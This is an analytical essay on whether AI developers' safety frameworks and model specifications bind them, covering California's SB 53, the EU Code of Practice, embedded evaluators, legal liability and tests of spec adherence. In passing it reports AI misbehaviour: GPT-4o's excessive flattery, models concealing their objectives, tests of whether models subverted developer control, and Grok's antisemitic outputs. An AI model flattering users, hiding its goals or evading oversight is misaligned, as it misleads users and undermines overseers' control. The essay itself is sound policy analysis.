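The theory of cheap talk roughly predicts this vagueness, although the companies may also be vague because nobody yet knows which numbers to choose. OpenAI did give a figure for one threshold. It would consider AI dangerously good at improving itself if, for several months, the AI produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

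The scores are a limited guide to safety. Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of the frameworks, so a careless company that writes well can score higher than a careful one that writes little. They also marked down discretionary wording, so a low score can reflect weak commitment as much as missing information. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Raters also disagree. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it considered more than the frameworks. If customers can't tell which company is more careful, neither gains much from being careful.

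### Evidence for later laws

Legislators might use the same documents differently. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. The report starts from what Bengio and colleagues also call the evidence dilemma: if governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, people may suffer serious harm first. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. It also gives public bodies the power to check companies' claims.

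In this account, a framework can be useful even if it never stops a release. If it reveals that a company tests for cyberattacks only once a year, legislators can require more frequent tests, and those in other states can learn from the results. New York and Illinois have already passed laws inspired by California's.

The argument is a good one for a government that does not yet know what to require. Its weakness is that companies write the evidence, and a developer that expects a frank disclosure to lead to a stricter law has a reason to be less frank. Legislators will not learn much from a law that collects documents as vague as those from 2025. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined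 OpenAI, and another co-author works at Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models inside OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators could then check some claims that readers now have to take on trust. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that outsiders working inside the company try to confirm or refute them. One of the claims Apollo is now testing at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A person with access to OpenAI's records might be able to check that claim, which nobody could do by reading a system card.

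Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR, giving six of its employees this access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

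METR published its first results on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay them. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

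Readers learned more here about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than the company had told them. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that it had passed that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is very useful information for anyone relying on a policy built around thresholds.

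However, readers could not see most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is more independent, but they still cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

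METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. This restores one condition for unravelling, since readers know that the evidence exists. They still can't treat its absence as bad news, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide it whatever it showed. Redactions had mattered less in an exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be that the speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret.

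In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The November reports answer part of this, because METR published a judgement less favourable than Anthropic's own public one, but the point about authority still holds. An evaluator doesn't need authority to inform people, and customers or governments would notice if Anthropic stopped working with METR. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording.

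OpenAI's programme, which it announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Its terms differ between the four participating organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and some internal tests, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request to see more. It can have non-public information removed from the report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused to show it.

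Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. NPR reports that many safety researchers agree (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A six-week visit is much less than they recommended, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

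### Staff as a source

Evaluators working inside a company can also question its staff. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but under the terms of their agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and OpenAI from careless remarks. But when an employee's word is the only evidence of a problem, OpenAI can keep the problem out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how that limits the report's conclusions.

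## What makes a published policy binding

A developer that publishes a safety policy keeps all the options it had before. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a company might want to give some up. One of his examples is a corporation's right to be sued, which lets it borrow because nobody would lend to a company that could refuse to repay without consequence. A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes believable in the same way, when breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it.

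### Following, breaking or rewriting

When a policy becomes inconvenient, the developer can follow it, break it or openly rewrite it. Following it costs B, the revenue and market position that the developer gives up. If the developer breaks the policy, outsiders find out with probability p. It then pays a fine F and suffers a reputational loss R as customers and staff leave, so the expected cost is p(F + R). Rewriting the policy costs K, the revision cost. A developer that weighs only these sums follows its policy if

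B < p(F + R) and B < K

Suppose, for illustration, that Marlow would lose $50 million by delaying a model as promised. If it secretly releases the model early, it has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The promise deters a secret breach only if the fine and the reputational loss together exceed $50 million / 0.3, or $166.7 million. The fine contributes little to that total, so the reputational loss must be more than about $166 million.

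Even a larger reputational loss won't make Marlow wait if it can rewrite the promise for $20 million.

| Reputational loss if caught | Expected cost of breaking | Marlow's choice if rewriting costs $20 million | Marlow's choice if rewriting costs $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $15.3 million | Breaks | Breaks |
| $100 million | $30.3 million | Rewrites | Breaks |
| $200 million | $60.3 million | Rewrites | Follows |

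If Marlow can easily rewrite its policy, a bigger threat to its reputation only leads it to revise the policy openly instead of breaching it secretly. Outsiders at least learn of the change, but Marlow releases the model just as early.

A developer will abandon a promise once keeping it costs more than the lower of p(F + R) and K. If that limit is $20 million, Marlow will keep a promise to run another week of tests but drop a promise to shelve a finished model. Unfortunately, the promises that matter most in an emergency tend to be expensive.

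The model leaves out a good deal. A regulator and the public may not discover the same breaches, so p should be split into two probabilities. B also depends on who is deciding, because a chief executive who dreads an accident will count a delay as a smaller loss than one who doesn't.

### What the AI laws add

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the safeguards, so a developer whose framework says it will consider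 a pause can comply by considering one.

SB 53's duty to comply covers only the compliance framework, so breaking a stronger promise in a voluntary policy isn't automatically a violation. But the law forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban probably doesn't cover a promise that was sincere when written but abandoned a year later.

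Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which adds little to K beyond the embarrassment of giving a reason. But a developer would struggle to loosen a rule, release a model and keep quiet until the 30 days were up, because by the day of release it must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework.

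The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The same amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

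European fines can be much larger. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Marlow, with its 30% chance of being caught and $50 million at stake, the maximum fines compare as follows.

| Rule | Largest fine | Reputational loss needed to deter a secret breach |
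|---|---|---|
| California; New York, first violation | $1 million | $166 million |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $164 million |
| California, before the bill was amended | $10 million | $157 million |
| New York, later violations, before the amendment | $30 million | $137 million |
| EU, if Marlow's turnover is $10 billion | $300 million | None |

Lawmakers' cuts in California and New York therefore changed little for a breach worth $50 million. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, which may matter more. If a court treated each day of an early release as a separate violation, the fine for 167 days would be large enough to deter Marlow even without any loss of reputation. The European figure is a maximum, and regulators seldom start there.

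A law can also deter violations by making them more likely to be caught. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If audits raised Marlow's chance of being caught from 30% to 90%, the reputational loss needed to deter it would fall from $166 million to about $55 million. New York's legislature dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final law but kept a rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York may yet become stricter, since the act gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

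The EU also limits what a developer can put in its framework. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). They can show compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of it, and of any update, within five business days of confirming it. They also log what they changed and why. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the Code, the imaginary developer goes ahead with training, release or use only when it judges the risk acceptable, and it reassesses its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

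In the model's terms, the Code raises K. A signatory that deletes an inconvenient safeguard must explain to a regulator why its framework is still state of the art, whereas California requires it to explain only why it made the change. But the Code leaves room for judgement about what risk is "acceptable", and the developer is the first to make that judgement.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, or where federal law overrides it. These exceptions include some cases where a developer might be under the most pressure to break its policy. For example, a promise not to supply a certain model could lose its legal force if a federal agency had a contract for that model.

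### Staff who report a breach

A regulator reading published documents won't learn that a developer skipped a test. The people who were supposed to run the test will know, so the law can raise the chance of detection by making it safer for them to report it.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, including by breaking its own framework, they can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. The employer can't retaliate or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A successful employee can also recover legal fees.

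Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter. Anthropic had already promised an anonymous channel for reporting non-compliance in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. An internal channel works well for breaches management doesn't know about, but the right to go to the Attorney General is much more useful when management chose the breach.

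These protections leave gaps. According to the analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments removed protection for contractors. Engineers whose jobs don't involve serious risks have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a report can make a fine more likely without losing the company any customers until the Attorney General sues. Because the fine is small and the damage to the company's reputation could be large, this secrecy removes much of the deterrent. Lawmakers exempted the reports because they might describe weaknesses that attackers could use.

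### Promises to consumers

American developers could be held to some of their promises before any of these laws existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, can act against deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

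The FTC used this general rule to enforce privacy policies. Federal law mostly didn't require companies to publish one, but from the late 1990s the FTC treated a company that broke its own policy as having deceived its customers. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), describe how the FTC's settlements grew into a body of rules that companies follow much as they would follow court decisions. Publishing a voluntary AI safety policy could make it enforceable in the same way.

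The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning shows that rewriting a published policy can have legal consequences. Gateway, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, but then did. It later changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC called the original rentals deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

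That principle raises K only where people have already relied on the old text. Gateway's customers had given the company their details and could not take them back. Users of an AI model have usually given nothing in return for a promise about the next model, so a developer that announces a looser framework in advance runs fairly little legal risk. A business that paid for a year's service because of a particular safeguard would have a stronger complaint.

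The sums were also small for Gateway because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, and each violation of that order can then cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. For an AI developer that has never been under such an order, F is close to zero for a first deceptive statement but could be huge once an order is in place.

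A frontier framework also may not matter to consumers' decisions in the way the FTC requires. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may care what happens to her messages, but she probably hasn't asked if the developer tests whether the chatbot can help make nerve agents. The FTC would have an easier case over a safeguard that a developer advertised to its customers.

### Promises to investors

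Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important. In most cases they must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts dismiss claims over puffery, meaning statements so vague or promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

Codes of conduct often fall into that category. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over conduct that breached it. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a resulting lawsuit by investors. The court considered such a code aspirational by nature, because it states how people should behave without guaranteeing that everyone does.

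Massey Energy fared worse when investors sued over its safety statements after an explosion killed 29 workers at one of its coal mines in 2010. Massey had repeatedly told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates to support the claim. In 2012, a federal court refused to dismiss the case, and the investors later settled for $265 million. A number that proves false is much easier to sue over than an aspiration, and repeating a claim to investors makes it harder to dismiss as advertising.

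Most framework language is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code. Phrases like "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, would carry little risk for a developer. A statement that outside testers had confirmed a filter's success rate would carry more, which gives developers another reason to write vaguely.

A deeper problem with using securities law to enforce safety policies is that investors can recover only if the share price falls. If a developer skips a promised delay and earns an extra $50 million, its shareholders are better off, and they have nothing to sue over unless the release later leads to an accident or scandal. The law therefore penalizes broken promises only indirectly, by making any resulting disaster more expensive for the developer.

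A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces stricter liability, because investors who bought under a misleading prospectus don't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. Companies usually respond by warning about every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. These warnings inform investors and make it harder for anyone to claim later that Anthropic had promised safety.

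### Who decides what a delay costs

Investors can push a company to break a safety policy as well as to keep it. If shareholders can replace the board, it will feel pressure to pursue all the money the company could gain by breaking the policy. Anthropic has arranged its ownership so that public shareholders have little power to replace its board.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. On other shareholder votes, a single share held by the seven founders'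 company will carry 50.1% of the votes.

Buyers of ordinary shares will split the remaining 49.9% and, according to the prospectus, generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share lapses once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The board also has a safety and risk committee, with two members so far.

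This structure lowers the pressure to break a policy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep one. The founders can still choose to drop a safeguard. The trust might stop them, because it chooses most directors and the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed changes only if the board approved them after consulting the trust. This is a useful obstacle to revision, because management must persuade people who gain nothing from an early release.

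Outsiders can't easily judge how much the trust could resist. Writing under a pseudonym before the prospectus appeared, loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust is not public, and presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one built around AI safety. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

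Outsiders have little standing to enforce the company's public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over the balancing duty if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, many funds would qualify. Customers and members of the public can't sue under this rule. Courts also give directors wide latitude in balancing the interests, so a director could approve a weaker framework without breaching the duty.

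The prospectus gives mixed signals about how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices and will not slow development unless the whole industry does. He adds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Such a company has a very high B for any safeguard that slows its research.

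Anthropic's conduct suggests that it will accept some losses to keep a restriction. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No regulator would have fined it for giving way. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost business as a result and is still fighting the designation in court. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation whichever side wins, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections.

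A month after the filing, Anthropic also delayed initial training of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive called a six-week delay "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This fits poorly with the view that Anthropic would slow down only alongside its competitors. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists the company's steps as voluntary actions in support of legislation he proposes. They are evidence about the people in charge, but offer little evidence of whether a published policy could have forced the delay on people who didn't want it.

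### When companies miss public targets

Because American fines are so low, the model depends heavily on reputation. Climate targets give a rare measure of how much reputation companies lose when they fail to do what they announced. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020.

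Of these companies, 88 (8%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on theirs, so outsiders could not tell what had happened. The remaining 633 met their targets.

The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant fall in the companies' share prices after the failures. Media coverage did not become more negative, environmental ratings did not drop, and shareholders did not put forward more environmental proposals. Yet ratings and media coverage had improved when companies announced the targets.

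If Marlow's chance of being caught were 3 in 88, the reputational loss needed to deter it would be about $1.5 billion, nine times as much as before. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, because journalists are not the only people who notice a breach, and reporters and rivals watch the leading AI developers far more closely than they watch the average company's emissions. But outsiders can compare emissions with a target, while a missed test or an untried safeguard leaves no figure to compare with the promise.

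The 88 failures are also too few to rule out modest effects, and investors may have guessed the outcome before 2020 ended, so the result doesn't prove that reputation never matters. It is stronger evidence that reputation can't work when nobody is checking.

The 320 companies that stopped reporting are the more worrying group for AI policies. They lost so little by dropping a target that they didn't even have to announce it. A commitment to disclose supports a commitment to act in such cases. If the law makes a developer publish the results it promised, it can't avoid the reputational loss by going silent, and K becomes a real penalty again.

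### Borrowing a stricter law

If people doubt a company's promises, it can try to make them more believable by placing itself under another jurisdiction's laws. John Coffee and René Stulz developed this idea, the bonding hypothesis, in the late 1990s to explain why foreign companies listed their shares in New York. Where courts at home gave small shareholders little protection, investors had little reason to believe a controlling owner's promise not to take the company's money. Listing in the US exposed the owner to American regulators and lawsuits, which should have made the promise credible and the shares more valuable.

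Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and Stulz found in *Why are foreign firms listed in the U.S. worth more?* (2004) that at the end of 1997, foreign companies listed in the US were worth 16.5% more, relative to their assets, than companies from the same countries without such listings. The difference was 37% for those on the main American exchanges. But companies with good prospects and honest owners may be more likely to list abroad, so the comparison doesn't show that the law caused the difference.

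In *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting U.S. securities laws?* (2005), Jordan Siegel found that the SEC and small shareholders had rarely enforced U.S. securities law effectively against foreign companies. He looked most closely at Mexico, where some insiders of companies listed in New York took assets from their firms and went unpunished. If these insiders had expected American law to stop them, they would probably have behaved better or not listed there.

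Some Mexican companies still benefited from listing in New York. Those that came through an economic downturn with a clean record later had better long-term access to outside finance. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the value of a listing better than legal liability did. A downturn gives insiders a reason and an opportunity to take what they can from the company, so lenders learn a lot when insiders don't. Companies that stayed clean may also have been stronger to begin with, which would have helped them borrow even if lenders had learned nothing from the downturn.

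Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2010, the US Supreme Court signalled that it would narrow the reach of American securities fraud law over foreign companies. If investors valued the threat of lawsuits, the affected shares should have fallen. In *What makes the bonding stick?* (2018), Amir Licht, Christopher Poliquin, Siegel and Xi Li found that the shares rose or barely moved.

AI developers now have similar ways to bind themselves. An American company that signs the European Code of Practice gives a foreign regulator a clearer standard to hold it to, and one that sells shares to the public accepts liability for its prospectus. Siegel's results suggest giving both less weight until someone enforces them. They also suggest that developers can earn credibility by voluntarily keeping a promise that requires a large sacrifice, as long as outsiders can see what they gave up.

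A share listing is also poorly suited to binding a firm to a safety policy, because the laws that come with a listing protect investors. That suited the foreign owners in the bonding hypothesis, who were making a promise to investors. A safety policy mostly protects other people, and the firm's shareholders may prefer to release a model early.

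## Model specifications, which address both the public and the model

A frontier safety framework has an effect only if people act on it. A model specification can also change a model directly, because developers can use the text in training. A model trained on a rule against flattery may flatter people less even if no customer reads the rule. Training on the rule does not bind the developer any further, since it can still delete the rule and train its next model on the opposite.

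A model specification's effect on the model doesn't depend on publication, because a developer could train the model just as well on a secret text. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, but Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that staff had been calling it the "soul" doc internally. A user had already extracted a version of it from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on such a document, so any effect the text had on that model came before its official release.

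### How the text enters training

Anthropic's method began with Constitutional AI, which its researchers described in 2022. The constitution then had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). A model answered a harmful request, used a written principle to criticise its answer, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a scoring model on those choices and used the scores to reward the main model during training.

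Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that the constitution now has a larger role. Claude writes material that helps it learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, and answers that fit the constitution's values. It also ranks possible answers. Anthropic can use all of this to train later versions of Claude. Askell and colleagues therefore wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, and they call it the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model.

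OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people. It calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and uses different training methods for different kinds of behaviour. One is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. They showed a model written safety rules and had it reason about them before answering. A second model, which could also see the rules, graded the responses. The researchers kept the responses it graded well, removed the rules from the prompts and trained the first model on these examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. They then rewarded it for further answers that the grader judged to follow the rules.

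Those rules were OpenAI's safety policies, so the method shows that the company can train models on written rules, but not that it trains them on every line of the Model Spec. The published text also leaves out some distinctions in OpenAI's internal policies. Outsiders therefore can't tell which sentences of the Model Spec OpenAI has used in training.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company had not yet used the draft in training, according to the trade publication *THE Journal*. Until it does, the code can affect Microsoft's models only through staff who work towards it or outsiders who read it and object.

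### Telling a fault from an intention

OpenAI's main argument for publishing its Model Spec is that a clear target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a business chatbot that must always reply with a single haiku. If a user asks for three to choose from, the correct response is one haiku. The user may think the model is broken, but under the Model Spec the business's instruction takes priority over the user's. A user who knows this can complain to the business, which can change the instruction, instead of to OpenAI.

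A harder case came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising foolish plans and encouraging harmful decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The Model Spec had contained a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" since February, but this hadn't prevented the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Trials with a small number of users looked favourable. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

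The published rule probably didn't cause the withdrawal either. The examples were embarrassing enough that a company with no specification would have had the same reason to act. OpenAI fixed the problem by bringing back the old model, not by training on the text. The rule did make it hard for OpenAI to defend the flattery as a matter of taste, and it gave critics a sentence to quote. It may have mattered more afterwards, when the company promised to test models more closely against its principles and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

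Relying on users to enforce a specification also has a weakness. In this case, many users liked the flattering answers, and their ratings helped cause the problem. A written rule against flattery records what the company wanted before the ratings came in, but it is useful only if somebody checks the model against it.

### What holds a developer to the text

OpenAI treats training that teaches behaviour contrary to the Model Spec as a serious bug. But it can always fix the bug by changing either the behaviour or the text, so the Model Spec doesn't bind it to change the behaviour.

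OpenAI risks little by making a small change to its Model Spec because few people are likely to notice. It keeps an archive of every version released since February 12, 2025, so anyone who compares two versions can find a deleted rule. But OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about every update.

Anthropic's promise is closer to a commitment to disclose. Askell and colleagues promise to be open, for example in system cards, about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, but that doesn't oblige Anthropic to correct the behaviour.

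The law covers model specifications only in part. SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risks, not a specification. Chan explains in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the European Code of Practice requires its signatories to submit their specifications to the AI Office. Signatories may also have to document how well their models follow the parts that bear on systemic risks, such as rules against manipulating people. That duty probably doesn't cover the other parts, including a rule that the model should obey the law. In the United States, an executive order requires models that the federal government buys to answer factual questions truthfully and be open about ideological judgements. A developer could comply with the order and still ignore most of its own specification.

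Some passages of the Model Spec are commitments about OpenAI's own conduct. The company promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site. Breaking such a promise while continuing to publish it could count as deception, and keeping it could cost a lot of money, so these are among the few parts of a specification that might bind the company. However, outsiders can't see the hidden instructions or what OpenAI rewards in training.

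Each company's specification also leaves out some models. Askell and colleagues exclude certain models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses, and the Model Spec covers the models behind OpenAI's products. Models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable, can therefore fall outside its specification.

Other instructions can override much of the Model Spec, even for the models it covers. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) counted 405 rules in the August 2026 version, including 205 at the two levels that neither users nor businesses can override. An instruction can override the other 200, so an outsider who sees a model break one of them has to know what instructions the model had received before calling this a fault.

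Chan attributes a wave of antisemitic comments by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. He points out that the risk framework xAI published the following month described no safeguards against such unauthorised changes.

### Measuring adherence

Chan argues that without evidence that models follow a specification, people may trust a model that does not follow its rules, and a developer can respond to public criticism by changing the specification without changing the model. Researchers began testing adherence systematically in 2025.

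Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether a company's models follow the company's own rules, using another copy of its model as the judge. This is a minimal standard, since a developer has little basis to dispute its own model's reading of the text. They divided three documents into statements, generated 20 prompts for each, and had the judge mark every answer as compliant or not.

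| Company | Document | Statements | Prompts | Share of answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The ranking means less than it appears to. The companies' models were tested against different rules, and Chan doubts that the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also generated all the prompts, in a search that used its own answers, so the prompts may have tested its weaknesses more than those of competing models. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The study does show that a company's own model finds many violations when it applies that company's rules.

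OpenAI released its own test of compliance with the Model Spec in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 of the spec's clauses, with a note for each on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

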